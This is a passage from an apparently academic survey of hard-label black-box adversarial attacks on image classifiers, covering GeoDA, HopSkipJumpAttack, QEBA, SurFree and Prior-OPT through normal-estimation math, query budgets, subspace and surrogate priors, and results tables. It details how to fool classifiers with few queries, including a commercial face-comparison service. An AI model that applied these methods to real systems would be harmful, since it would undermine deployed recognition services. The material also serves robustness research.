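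They tested the rule on a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They compared the estimated direction with the true gradient at six stages of the attack, between the 10th and 60th iterations, using five radii from 0.01 to 100 times their proposed value. The proposed value gave the highest average cosine similarity between the two. Subtracting the average label improved the estimate, mainly at the other radii, where the labels were more unbalanced.

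However, their appendix defines the proposed radius with an extra factor of 10 that the main text omits. If the search tolerance was the same, the best radius was ten times the one in the published rule. This fits the calculation, in which somewhat longer probes also do better. The experiment also gives some evidence of curvature, because the estimates got worse at 10 and 100 times the proposed radius. On a plane, longer probes would only have reduced the effect of the offset. Clipping to valid pixel values may also have made the estimates worse, as the longest probes were about a third as long as the distance to the image.

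Rahmati and colleagues instead look for the σ at which the labels split evenly. To show how the split depends on σ, they took one random boundary point of an ImageNet classifier and queried 1,000 probes at values of σ from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹, or probe lengths from 0.00004 to 39. The share of correct labels was zero at both ends and close to one half in between.

Their rule also works where the boundary is curved. If the labels split evenly because the effects of an offset and the curvature cancel, the estimate is still nearly as good as it is for a flat boundary.

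The longest probes probably failed because the noise ruined the image, not because of curvature at the boundary point. If the boundary bent away from the image there, long probes would get too many correct labels, but these got none. A test at one point also can't show how much the best σ varies between images.

### Where an exact normal leads

Even if the attacker knows the normal exactly, one step along it from the image isn't enough when the boundary is curved. The normal at the current boundary point differs from the normal at the boundary point nearest the image, so the attacker has to repeat the step.

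Consider a spherical boundary of radius R = 1/κ with the image inside, at distance r from the nearest boundary point. Let θ_t be the angle at the image between the direction to the current boundary point and the direction to the nearest one. The normal at the current point lies on the line from the sphere's centre through that point. Applying the law of sines to the triangle formed by the centre, the image and the boundary point gives

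sin θ_{t+1} = (r_t/R) sin θ_t.

Near the end of the search, r_t is close to r, so each step multiplies the angle by κr. The excess distance r_t − r is proportional to the square of the angle, so each step multiplies the excess by (κr)². The excess falls by 75% per step when κr is 0.5, but by only 19% when κr is 0.9.

If the image is outside the sphere, the boundary bends away from it. The angle shrinks by the same factor, but each step takes the attacker to the other side of the nearest point. If κr exceeds 1, which is possible here, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the attacker may miss the wrongly labelled region. When the boundary bends towards the image, κr can't exceed 1 at the nearest point, as explained earlier.

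On a general smooth boundary, each principal direction has its own factor, κᵢr. The direction whose curvature is largest in magnitude eventually determines the speed of convergence, and the mean curvature has no effect on it. At the saddle with curvatures of 0.8/r and −0.8/r, for example, the attacker can estimate the normal almost as well as on a plane, but each exact step reduces the excess distance by only 36%, so reducing it to a tenth takes about five steps.

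### The convergence theorem in GeoDA

Rahmati and colleagues prove that their attack converges to the minimal distance if κr < 1. They let the number of queries per iteration go to infinity, so that every estimated normal is exact. The excess distance then shrinks by a constant factor λ per iteration.

They use the same law of sines, but give the factor as (κr)²(1 − κr)/(1 + κr) instead of (κr)². The two differ because one equation in the proof puts the image inside the ball and another puts it outside. The printed formula is too optimistic when κr is large. At κr = 0.8 it gives 0.07, while the correct factor is 0.64. Its maximum for κr below 1 is about 0.09, so it can't account for the 0.6 they use in their experiments.

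The proof works through only the case in which the boundary bends towards the image and treats the opposite case as similar. For that second case, the proof also has the distance falling as the angle grows, when it should rise. Convergence still holds for κr < 1 if the attacker starts close enough to the nearest point. The second case matters because networks' boundaries seem to bend away from the image more often than towards it.

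### Shorter steps tolerate more curvature

Chen and colleagues start each step from the boundary point instead of the image. Let η be the length of the step as a fraction of the current distance. With an exact normal, near the nearest point, this multiplies the angle in each principal direction by

(1 − ηκᵢr)/(1 + η),

where κᵢ is positive if the boundary bends away from the image (by calculation). A small η makes the attack slower on a plane but more stable on a curved boundary. At iteration 16, for example, η is 1/4. On a plane, each step multiplies the angle by 0.8, whereas a step from the image would reach the nearest point at once. If the boundary bends away with κr = 1.5, the shorter step halves the angle, and a step from the image makes it 1.5 times larger.

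This explains why their convergence theorem has no condition like κr < 1. It requires that the score difference S is twice differentiable with a locally Lipschitz continuous gradient, and that the gradient's length stays above some positive constant on the boundary. The curvature can then be large as long as it is bounded, because η shrinks over time. In return, the theorem has a weaker conclusion, that the attack converges to a stationary point, where the line to the image is perpendicular to the boundary. This need not be the nearest boundary point.

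The attack uses steps of r_t/√t, so q = ½, which is just outside the range the theorem covers. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this choice did best among the schemes tested. Steps proportional to r_t/t, or to r_t without decay, converged slightly more slowly, and constant step sizes did worse. A grid search for the best step used more queries at first but eventually converged at a similar rate.

### Dividing queries between iterations

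With a limited budget, the attacker has to choose between a few accurate normals and many rough ones. Rahmati and colleagues assume that estimating the normal from N_i queries adds an error proportional to r_i/√N_i to the distance in iteration i. Each later iteration multiplies this error by λ. After T iterations, the total is proportional to

Σ λ^(T−i) r_i/√N_i.

To minimise it for a fixed total number of queries, the derivative with respect to each N_i must equal the same constant, which gives N_i proportional to (λ^(−i) r_i)^(2/3). If r_i is nearly constant, as it is late in the attack, the number of queries should grow by a factor of λ^(−2/3) per iteration. Early errors have more iterations in which to shrink, so the attacker can use rougher estimates at the start.

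Rahmati and colleagues use λ = 0.6 and spend 70 queries on the first estimate. Each batch is then 1.41 times as large as the one before, and I calculate a total of about 5,000 queries after 10 iterations and 20,000 after 14. Their results show the same iteration counts for those budgets. The last of the 14 batches has about 5,900 queries, or 29% of the total. The batches of Chen and colleagues grow much more slowly, as 100√t at iteration t. With 20,000 queries, their attack completes 42 iterations, and its last batch has about 650 queries.

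The error bound behind this allocation is too loose to predict distances. For ImageNet, the last batch alone adds about five times the minimal distance to the allowed error (by calculation). The proof also converts an error in the normal's direction into an error in distance using the length of the estimated normal, even though the attacker has already scaled that length to one.

The exponent is not reliable either. Near the nearest point, the excess distance depends on the square of the angular error, so an error in the normal adds a term proportional to 1/N_i instead of 1/√N_i. The same minimisation then gives a growth factor of λ^(−1/2), or 1.29 for λ = 0.6. This version assumes small angular errors, which would require far more than 20,000 queries on ImageNet, so neither exponent is well justified at the budgets attackers use. Both versions still favour spending more queries in later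 iterations.

Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 by running the attack on ten images they didn't use in the main experiments. The distances were largest when λ was close to 0, which puts all the queries into a single iteration, or close to 1, which spreads them evenly. If 0.6 were the true convergence factor, κr would be about 0.77, but this isn't a measurement of curvature because they tuned λ on ten images with noisy normals.

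They then compared the three allocations on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images. Growing batches did best and a single batch did worst. If the boundary were flat, a single batch would do at least about as well as the others, so its poor result is good evidence that the boundary curves noticeably between the distant starting point and the image. The advantage of growing batches over equal ones is weaker evidence of curvature, because noise in the estimates could also produce it.

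## Searching in a subspace or along a prior direction

So far, the attacker has treated every direction as equally likely to be the normal. In practice, they know that neighbouring pixels usually affect a classifier in similar ways, and they can often download a similar network and calculate its gradients. Using this knowledge can save far more queries than finding a better way to combine labels, because simple averaging already needs at most about 2.2 times the minimum number of queries on a flat boundary.

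### Part of the normal in fewer dimensions

Suppose the attacker draws all probes from an m-dimensional subspace. Let Pw again be the part of w inside it, and call its length ρ (without an index, to keep it apart from the labels ρᵢ). On a flat boundary, a probe's label depends only on its component along Pw, so the labels contain no information about the rest of w. The estimator works as before, but in m dimensions instead of d, and its alignment with w is about

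ρ/√(1 + π(m − 1)/(2N)).

Reducing m increases the second factor but usually reduces ρ. For example, a subspace with as many dimensions as a 56×56 colour image has m = 9,408, a sixteenth of the dimensions of a 224×224 image. With 1,000 probes, the second factor is 0.25, compared with an alignment of 0.065 for probes from the full space. The subspace therefore gives the better estimate if it contains more than 26% of w's length. A random subspace of this size contains about 25%, so the attacker only has to choose slightly better than chance. The threshold rises to 32% with 10,000 probes and 58% with 100,000.

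The subspace also limits how close the attacker can get. If they never leave it, the nearest point they can reach on a hyperplane is at distance r/ρ. The query law for a distant start becomes

(r/r_Q)² ≈ ρ²(1 − exp(−2Q/(πm))).

The table gives the resulting distances for ImageNet with m = 9,408, all calculated.

| Probes Q | Full space | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.4r | 13.0r | 7.8r | 5.6r |
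| 5,000 | 6.9r | 6.2r | 3.7r | 2.7r |
| 20,000 | 3.5r | 3.9r | 2.3r | 1.7r |
| 100,000 | 1.7r | 3.3r | 2.0r | 1.4r |

The full-space search overtakes the subspace search after about 67,000 probes at ρ = 0.5 and after about 12,000 at ρ = 0.3. An attacker with a large probe budget should therefore start in the subspace and switch to the full space later.

### Three subspaces for images

*QEBA* keeps the loop of Chen and colleagues but draws the probes from one of three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions. To sample from the first, the attacker draws 56×56 noise and enlarges it to 224×224 by interpolation. To sample from the second, the attacker draws random values for the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. The third is spanned by the leading principal components of gradients from five other ImageNet networks.

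The measured ρ was 0.5 for a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, so the subspace held a quarter of the normal's squared length. That works out to five times as much per dimension inside the subspace as outside it. *QEBA* gives the expected alignment for 100 probes as about 0.02 in the full space and 0.06 in the subspace. The subspace figure is too high, since the paper's formula gives 0.04 and a value of 0.06 would require a ρ of 0.73.

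In targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images, all three subspaces helped. After 5,000 queries, 16% of the full-space attacks had come within a distance of 12.3, compared with 36% to 42% of the subspace attacks. For a distance of 3.9 after 20,000 queries, the share rose from 28% to between 66% and 70%. (The distances are converted from mean squared errors.)

The principal components did no better than enlarged noise, although calculating them takes five networks and a very large set of gradients. *QEBA* suggests that 280,000 gradients were too few for 150,528 dimensions. The figure of 280,000 is doubtful, because the images supposedly came from the ImageNet validation set, which has only 50,000. A simpler explanation is that most of the benefit comes from smoothness.

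Rahmati and colleagues restrict their probes to the low-frequency subspace through the covariance matrix Σ = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ, where the sᵢ are m wave patterns of length one. They note that a full-rank Σ is sufficient to recover w, but this one has rank m, so the average recovers only Pw. On ResNet-50, the perturbations were about 27% smaller than in the full space, but the gain shrank as the number of queries grew. Using the subspace reduced the median distance from 11.76 to 8.16 at 1,000 queries, from 3.35 to 2.51 at 5,000, and from 1.06 to 1.01 at 20,000. The flat model predicts a shrinking gain, because a confined attack slows down as it approaches r/ρ.

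### Curvature inside the subspace

The theorem in *QEBA* assumes that the score difference S has a Lipschitz continuous gradient near the boundary point, the probes are perpendicular to one another, and the subspace has an orthonormal basis. For very short probes, the expected alignment is then about 0.80ρ√(N/m), which agrees with the formula above when N is well below m. Curvature multiplies this alignment by at least the factor given earlier for the full space, with m in place of d and K/ρ in place of the curvature bound K. The factor printed in *QEBA* omits this ρ, which is needed because S rises only ρ times as steeply inside the subspace as it does along w, so its second-order terms matter more. Without the ρ, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions seems to allow probes four times as long. The more general theorem by Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Projection Based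 Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, includes ρ correctly by dividing by the length of the projected gradient.

This happens because a slice that cuts a curved surface at a slant is more tightly curved than a slice that contains the normal. At ρ = 0.5, the attacker faces twice the curvature. The longest usable probe therefore grows by a factor of ρ√(d/m), which is 2 here. The subspace improves the alignment of small batches by the same factor.

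By this measure, the 200 curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found on LeNet would be even better to search, with a factor of 2.5 (calculated from the share of DeepFool's perturbations that lies in them). But the boundary also bends most in these directions, so a subspace chosen because it contains much of the normal may also contain much of the curvature.

### Learned generators and the choice of scale

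Li and colleagues replace the fixed subspace with a neural network that turns a short random vector into a perturbation. They train it on gradient images from other classifiers, as an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (VAE) or a generative adversarial network (GAN). Their theorem requires both the generator and S to be Lipschitz continuous and smooth near the boundary point. The lower bound on the alignment has the generator's largest stretch in any direction in its denominator, and the upper bound has the smallest. If the largest stretch is 100 times the smallest, the upper bound is at least 100 times the lower bound.

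For a given derivative of the generator, a linear generator has the highest lower bound, because any nonlinearity adds error. But Li and colleagues prove that some nonlinear generators have a higher lower bound than linear ones. When the random vectors are short enough, only the generator's derivative matrix J matters, and the probes are Gaussian with covariance JJᵀ. The expected estimate then points along JJᵀw, which tilts it towards the directions that the generator stretches most. This helps if normals usually have large components in those directions.

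Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, ask how large m should be. The flat model has a simple answer. Sort the available directions by how much of the normal they usually hold, and keep adding them as long as the next one holds more squared length than

ρ²/(m + 2N/π),

where ρ and m describe the directions already included (by calculation). The best m therefore grows with the batch size. There is no single best scale for an image, only one for each budget.

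Zhang and colleagues derive the same trade-off from a bound for general generators. Besides smoothness, they assume that J has full rank and that one of its columns points along the projected gradient while all the others are perpendicular to it. This removes the tilt just described. They merged similar columns of their ImageNet generator and found that the resulting groups were mostly perpendicular to one another. This check does not test the more demanding part of the assumption, that one column points along the gradient.

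Their bound for a finite number of queries is also very loose. For 28×28 colour noise, it guarantees nothing at 95% confidence below about 15 million probes, even if all directions are stretched equally and the boundary is flat. The alignment formula gives 0.46ρ with only 1,000 probes. The bound is so loose because the proof bounds each coordinate of a random unit vector by 1, when a typical coordinate is only about 1/√m.

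To find the scale in practice, Zhang and colleagues train a GAN that starts with tiny gradient images and doubles their resolution in stages. They run the attack on ten validation images for 1,000 queries at each scale and stop when a larger scale increases the average distance. The chosen scale was 28×28 for all four datasets and 56×56 for a commercial face-comparison service.

The agreement between datasets is less informative than it looks, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images had been enlarged to 224×224, and 28×28 is the original resolution of the digits and nearly that of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The enlargement may also partly explain why low frequencies had much larger coefficients than high ones in ten gradients from the CIFAR-10 network, because the images given to that network had little high-frequency content.

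The following table shows the share of targeted attacks on ResNet-18 networks that came within a set distance after 2,000 queries. The distance differs between datasets, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Source of the probes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full space | 2% | 26% | 20% | 24% |
| Enlarged noise | 60% | 82% | 80% | 54% |
| Low frequencies | 42% | 70% | 70% | 52% |
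| Principal components | 4% | 58% | 72% | 46% |
| Autoencoder | 46% | 76% | 20% | 44% |
| VAE | 58% | 82% | 46% | 28% |
| GAN at the chosen scale | 78% | 94% | 90% | 54% |

Each figure comes from 50 pairs of images, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Enlarged noise, which requires no training, matched or beat both autoencoders on every dataset. The GAN beat enlarged noise on three datasets but not on ImageNet. Training a generator seems to help mainly when the images are all alike.

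### Borrowing a normal from another network

An attacker who has a similar network, called a surrogate, can compute that network's normal g without querying the target. Let α be the cosine between g and w. By the alignment formula, on ImageNet g is as good a direction as the attacker would get from about 2,400 full-space probes if α = 0.1, or about 9,900 if α = 0.2.

Rahmati and colleagues use g to bias the probes. They set the covariance matrix to

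Σ = βI + (1 − β)ggᵀ,

where β is between 0 and 1 and the attacker chooses it according to how much they trust the surrogate. The expected estimate then points along βw + (1 − β)αg. In one experiment, they ran DeepFool on a ResNet-34 to get g and attacked a ResNet-50. The prior improved the results clearly, but these two networks are close relatives.

In high dimensions, β has to be very small to make any difference, because g is only one direction out of 150,528. Suppose α = 0.2 and the attacker uses 1,000 probes. With β = 0.5, the alignment is 0.066, almost the same as without a surrogate. With β = 0.01, it rises to 0.125, but g alone would give 0.2. If the attacker estimated the rest of the normal separately and combined it with g using the best weights, the alignment would be 0.21 (all values are calculated). A separate estimate avoids mixing g with the noise from all the other directions,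 as biased probes do.

In 2019, Brunner and colleagues had already added biases of this kind to the random walk of the Boundary Attack. They replaced its Gaussian steps with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, and pushed the steps towards a surrogate's gradient with a strength set by experiment. In a later comparison on a vision transformer (ViT), with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the biased walk reached an average distance of 20.1 after 2,000 queries, ahead of Sign-OPT at 25.3. By 10,000 queries it had fallen behind, at 9.6 to Sign-OPT's 4.6, because the walk still gets little information from each label.

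### Calculating the weight of the prior

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) treats how much the attacker should trust the surrogate as an optimisation problem, for attacks that see scores. The best estimator is the one that, after rescaling, has the smallest expected squared distance to the true gradient. For estimates of length one, this is the estimator with the largest expected alignment.

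Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, use a surrogate model to guide attacks that see only labels and search over directions. The guide is the surrogate's gradient of g(v), the distance to the boundary along direction v. They first find the surrogate's boundary along v by binary search, which requires no queries to the target. Then they hold that distance fixed and differentiate the surrogate's score difference with respect to v. The score difference is zero everywhere on the boundary, so the result is proportional to the surrogate's gradient of g(v).

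Next, Ma and colleagues make the surrogate's gradient p and a set of random vectors orthonormal. The direction in their span closest to the true gradient is the true gradient's projection onto that span, which weights each vector by its cosine with the true gradient. The random vectors' cosines are all of similar size, so it is good enough to estimate only their signs, using one query each. The cosine of p may be much larger or smaller, so they measure it.

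Their attack, Prior-OPT, first combines the random vectors into a single direction u by adding them up with their signs. It then measures how fast the distance changes along p and along u:

estimate = [(g(v + εp) − g(v))/ε] p + [(g(v + εu) − g(v))/ε] u.

With one surrogate, this takes two extra distance measurements per round. The squared alignments of the two parts add up. For q vectors in total, the mean squared alignment is

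α² + (1 − α²)(2(q − 2)/π + 1)/(d − 1).

Their simpler variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, also uses one query to get a sign for p, so p has the same weight as each random vector. For CIFAR-10 with q = 200, they calculate that it beats Sign-OPT only when |α| is between about 0.014 and 0.611. The lower limit is the typical cosine of a random direction. The upper limit exists because equal weights dilute a very good prior with 199 nearly useless vectors. With a perfect prior, the alignment would be 1/√200, or about 0.07.

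Even between these limits, equal weights lose most of the alignment that the surrogate could add. On CIFAR-10, one prior raises the alignment of Prior-Sign-OPT from 0.204 to at most 0.215, at α = 0.33, while Prior-OPT reaches 0.38 with the same prior. On ImageNet with α = 0.1, the alignment rises from 0.029 to 0.036 with equal weights and to 0.104 with measured ones (all calculated from the methods' formulas).

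According to Ma and colleagues, a single prior improves on Sign-OPT when α² exceeds about 2/(πd), which on ImageNet means an α above 0.002. This does not count the queries needed to measure distances. If each measurement takes 9 to 16 queries that the attacker could have used for random probes, the threshold for α rises to about 0.01, which is still low.

### When the prior is wrong

A badly chosen subspace is hard to detect from the labels, because they still split evenly and every batch still produces a direction. The attacker sees only that the distance stops falling, for example at 10r if ρ is 0.1.

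A wrong surrogate direction g makes the gradient estimate worse when its weight is fixed. If the attacker adds g and the label-based estimate in equal parts and g is useless, alignment with the true gradient falls by 29%, and making up for this takes about twice as many probes. Measuring the weight avoids most of the loss, because the distance to the boundary barely changes along a useless direction, so its measured weight is close to zero.

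An attacker can also use the labels from ordinary probes to check whether a surrogate is worth using, long before those labels are enough to determine the normal on their own. With 1,000 full-space probes on ImageNet, the cosine between ŵ and g should be about 0.065α, while chance alone would produce values of about 0.0026. An α of 0.2 gives 0.013, five times the chance level (by calculation).

In the experiments, using measured weights did not always prevent a surrogate from making the attack worse. Against ViT with a ResNet-50 surrogate, Prior-OPT did better than Sign-OPT after 1,000 untargeted queries (42.8 compared with 51.1, where lower is better) but worse after 10,000 (5.2 compared with 4.6). In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT ended at 11.1 and Sign-OPT at 8.3. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate worsened Prior-OPT's targeted result to 12.7.

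Part of the explanation may be that a prior eventually stops helping. On a plane, once the attacker has moved as far along g as is useful, the rest of the normal is perpendicular to g, and the surrogate provides no more information. The attacker still makes two distance measurements in every round. At 16 queries each, these add about 16% to a round of 200, which is enough to account for the untargeted gap at 10,000 queries.

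This alone doesn't explain the gap in targeted attacks. In those attacks, the surrogate may not predict the target class anywhere along the ray. Ma and colleagues then substitute another class, so the prior describes a different boundary. Errors in the measured weights are another possible cause, since the theorem assumes exact slopes. Prior-Sign-OPT doesn't measure these slopes, and with the same two surrogates it ended at 7.5, slightly better than Sign-OPT.

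### Flatness or knowledge of the normal?

Subspace attacks have an advantage because of where the normals lie. On a flat boundary, no label-only attack without prior information can reliably get closer than about 10.4r with 1,000 queries on ImageNet, but a subspace with ρ = 0.5 brings the attacker to 7.8r. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that the boundary would be at least as flat in a random subspace of the same size. However, a random subspace would give almost the same alignment as the full space and keep the attacker at about 4r or farther. Running an attack in such a subspace would be a useful control.

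The surrogate experiments come close to this kind of control because the target and its boundary stay the same and only the prior changes. The table shows the average distance Prior-OPT reached after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Sign-OPT is the version without a prior.

| Target | No prior | ResNet-50 | Two surrogates | Five surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
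| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.63 | 4.90 | 2.58 |
| GC ViT (a transformer) | 7.19 | 5.95 | 3.75 | 2.16 |

A ResNet-50 more than halved the distance for its larger relative but reduced it by only 3% for the Swin Transformer. When Ma and colleagues added ConViT, another transformer, the distance for Swin fell by about half. Swin's boundary was equally flat in both cases, so the improvement must come from a better guess at its normal.

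The flatness of the boundary still determines how long such a guess remains useful. Where the normal changes direction quickly from one boundary point to the next, an old estimate soon stops being useful, and the surrogate helps only if its own boundary curves in the same way.

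## Comparing attacks by distance reached per query

Papers that introduce an attack run several attacks on the same images, stop each one after a fixed number of queries, and compare the median or mean distance reached. Some instead report a success rate, the share of images for which the attack came within a set distance. These papers rarely measure the boundary itself. Their comparisons are a good guide to which attack to use on a similar network, but they are weaker evidence about how flat the boundary is, because an attack can reach a smaller distance because of its starting point, search space or step rule, whatever the boundary's shape.

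### How much a better distance proves

In the flat model, a label-only attack without prior information can get at most about 1.5 times as close as simple averaging, as long as the number of queries is far below the dimension. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet, for example, simple averaging ends at 15.4r, and the limit for such attacks is about 10.4r. If an attack gets much more than 1.5 times as close as one that averages labels competently, it must have started closer, used prior information about the normal, or handled curvature better.

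The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it comes within √(0.001d) of the original image, which is 12.3 for a 224×224 image. An attack that ended at 13 instead of 12 on every image would therefore score zero instead of 100%.

Average query counts are even easier to misread, because researchers often calculate them over successful attacks only. With a limit of 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues report an average of 164 for Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJumpAttack and 312 for RayS, which flips the signs of blocks of pixels. But HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on only 20.5% of the images, compared with 89.5% for RayS, and its average is low because it leaves out the hard ones.

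### GeoDA's comparison from 2020

Rahmati and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 350 correctly classified ImageNet images. The table gives the median Euclidean distances for untargeted attacks in the full space. They left out OPT because HopSkipJumpAttack had already beaten it by a wide margin.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Iterations at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
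| Boundary Attack | 47.92 | 24.67 | 5.13 | 800 |
| qFool | 16.05 | 7.52 | 1.12 | 3 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 | 42 |
| GeoDA | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 | 14 |

GeoDA reached the smallest distance at every budget. HopSkipJumpAttack's distance was 1.2 times as large at the two smaller budgets and 1.7 times as large at 20,000 queries. GeoDA also needed fewer iterations, which saves time because an attacker can send all the probes of one iteration to the classifier together.

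The same table lists two attacks that use gradients, DeepFool at 0.026 and the attack of Carlini and Wagner at 0.034. Rahmati and colleagues don't state the scale of these two rows, and there are reasons to doubt that it matches GeoDA's. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 0.026 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about a sixtieth of one grey level, while one of length 1.06, GeoDA's best distance, changes each by 0.7 grey levels (both by calculation). Ford and colleagues found a perturbation of length 0.024 for a single picture, but a median this small over 350 images needs confirmation. Until the scale is known, the ratio of 41 between GeoDA's best distance and DeepFool's is not evidence of how far GeoDA was from the nearest boundary point.

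The query budgets are also uncertain, because an appendix lists the main table's three GeoDA distances for ResNet-50 at 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries instead. The main table is more likely to be right, because its 6, 10 and 14 iterations fit the attack's query schedule at the larger budgets. For ResNet-101, the appendix gives distances of 17.91, 6.38 and 1.87.

The advantage of a subspace depended strongly on the norm. At 20,000 queries, restricting the probes to low frequencies reduced GeoDA's median Euclidean distance by only 5%. For the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, the same restriction reduced the distance by two thirds, from 0.009 to 0.003.

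### Testing the flat model on GeoDA's figures

GeoDA steps from the image along its newest estimate of the normal. If the boundary is a plane at distance r, the attack therefore reaches it at a distance of r divided by the alignment between the last batch's estimate and the true normal. This alignment can be calculated using the batch's size, which follows from the schedule of growing batches described earlier. Multiplying the measured distance by the calculated alignment gives the distance at which a plane would have to lie to produce that measurement.

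| Total queries | Last batch | Alignment | Measured distance | Implied distance to the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.040 | 11.76 | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.079 | 3.35 | 0.27 |
| 20,000 | 5,900 | 0.155 | 1.06 | 0.16 |

If the boundary were one plane, the last column would be constant. The alignments imply a 3.9-fold fall in distance, but the measured distance fell 11-fold. The doubt about the budgets doesn't matter here, because the calculation for 500 and 10,000 queries also gives 3.9. Averaging each estimate with the earlier ones, as Rahmati and colleagues suggest, would raise the prediction only to 4.3. Differences between images don't explain the gap either, because on planes every image's distance would shrink by the same factor, and so would the median.

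The query law for a plane predicts a 4.4-fold drop in distance, but the distance fell 7.9-fold for HopSkipJumpAttack and 14-fold for qFool, so GeoDA's step rule isn't the only reason distances fall more than predicted. More iterations let an attacker follow a curved boundary, but they don't explain qFool's improvement, which was the largest, because qFool used three iterations at every budget.

A more plausible explanation is that, on a curved boundary, an accurate estimate of the normal leads to a boundary point closer to the image, where the tangent plane is more useful for the next step. A poor estimate leads to a point far from the image, where the tangent plane is farther away than the nearest part of the boundary, so even a good next estimate describes the wrong plane. This fits the falling values in the last column. The attacker may also cross from one wrong class to another whose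 surface is closer, which would have the same effect even if each surface were flat. The published medians aren't enough to distinguish these two explanations.

Rahmati and colleagues also tried a version that tests the estimated hyperplane more directly. It changes as few pixel values as possible, pushing the most promising ones to the limit of the valid range until the image crosses the hyperplane, with no further search for the real boundary. With 10,000 queries, it changed a median of 2.36% of the values (about 3,600) and fooled the network on 91.17% of the images. So crossing the estimated hyperplane usually meant crossing the real boundary, even when the changes to those values were large. However, they first moved the hyperplane outwards by an adjustable margin, which raises the success rate. The white-box attack SparseFool also needed to change far fewer values, only 0.23%.

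### Four steps and what they assume

qFool, which Yujia Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard published in 2019, is the closest relative of GeoDA. The attacker estimates a normal from labels and searches for the boundary from the image along that direction. Rahmati and colleagues describe it as a special case of their framework with heuristic settings. Both steps assume that the boundary stays close to its tangent plane all the way from the current boundary point to the new one.

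SurFree (2021) searches for closer boundary points without estimating the boundary's normal. The attacker draws a random direction perpendicular to the line segment from the image to the current boundary point, and the two directions define a plane through the image. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on that line closest to the image lies on the circle that has the segment as its diameter. The attacker queries points on both halves of the circle to find the better half, then does a binary search over the angle.

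This assumes a straight boundary only in one two-dimensional slice, and the boundary tends to look nearly straight in slices along random directions. Even where it doesn't, the attacker's distance can't increase, because a point on the circle at angle β from the current direction is at distance r_t cos β, which is never more than r_t.

The Tangent Attack (2021) uses an estimated normal ŵ, as HopSkipJumpAttack does, but takes a different step. HopSkipJumpAttack moves from the boundary point straight along ŵ. The Tangent Attack instead places a half-ball around the boundary point, on the wrongly labelled side, and follows a tangent line from the original image to the half-ball. This line turns farther from the direction of the old boundary point than the straight step does. If the boundary is a plane and the normal is correct, the tangent line meets the boundary as close to the original image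 as any line through the half-ball can. A second version replaces the half-ball with half an ellipsoid to allow for curvature.

On a planar boundary, the tangent step and the semicircle search gain little over the straight step. For an attacker at 10r, with a gradient estimate from 1,000 ImageNet probes and a step a quarter as long as the current distance, the calculated new distance is 8.87r with the straight step, 8.84r with the tangent step, and 8.4r with a search along the full semicircle. In untargeted experiments by Xu and colleagues, the Tangent Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack were within about 5% of each other at every budget. In targeted attacks with 2,000 queries, the Tangent Attack was about 20% closer, so its step has benefits that don't appear in this example.

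The Triangle Attack (2022) relies least on flatness. The image, the current adversarial example and the next one form a triangle. If β is the angle at the image and α the angle at the current example, the law of sines gives

r_{t+1} = r_t sin α / sin(α + β).

The new distance is shorter whenever 2α + β is less than 180 degrees. The attacker proposes such a triangle, queries its third corner, and adjusts the angles according to the labels. If the angle at the third corner is 90 degrees, the formula becomes r_t cos β, which describes SurFree's circle. The attacker doesn't estimate a normal or return to the boundary after each step. But the directions come from a low-frequency subspace, so a good result with few queries may reflect knowledge of where normals tend to point.

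### Random directions or an estimated normal?

SurFree and normal estimation can be compared directly on a hyperplane because both add squared cosines to (r/r_t)². A random direction has an average squared cosine of about 1/d with the normal. A perfect search in one random plane therefore adds about 1/d on average, while each probe for a normal estimate adds 2/(πd), or about 0.64/d.

SurFree would win if a perfect search took a single query. If it takes ten, the gain is 0.10/d per query. The attacker could instead test only one point in each plane and move on. With the best choice of angle, this succeeds about 12% of the time and gains 0.17/d per query. Normal estimation is better by a factor of about four to six, or slightly less after counting its binary searches. (These are calculations for a distant start.)

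Xu and colleagues found the opposite at small budgets. After 2,000 queries, SurFree was 14% closer than HopSkipJumpAttack on one network and 25% closer on another, though by 10,000 queries it was farther away on both. The flat model predicts that SurFree should be about twice as far away throughout. One possible explanation is that SurFree uses smooth random directions, which have a larger component along the normal than the average direction does. Xu and colleagues list SurFree among the methods that don't reduce the dimension, so any such benefit would have to come from how it draws directions in the full space. Another possible explanation is that normals estimated at distant boundary points are poor guides to the nearest boundary point.

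### Thirteen baselines in December 2025

Xu and colleagues ran a broader comparison than the one from 2020. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and on the Swin Transformer. Their method, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT by estimating the gradient at a look-ahead direction, which blends the current direction with past movement. PARS-OPT also uses surrogate networks. The table gives mean distances for some of their untargeted attacks.

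| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
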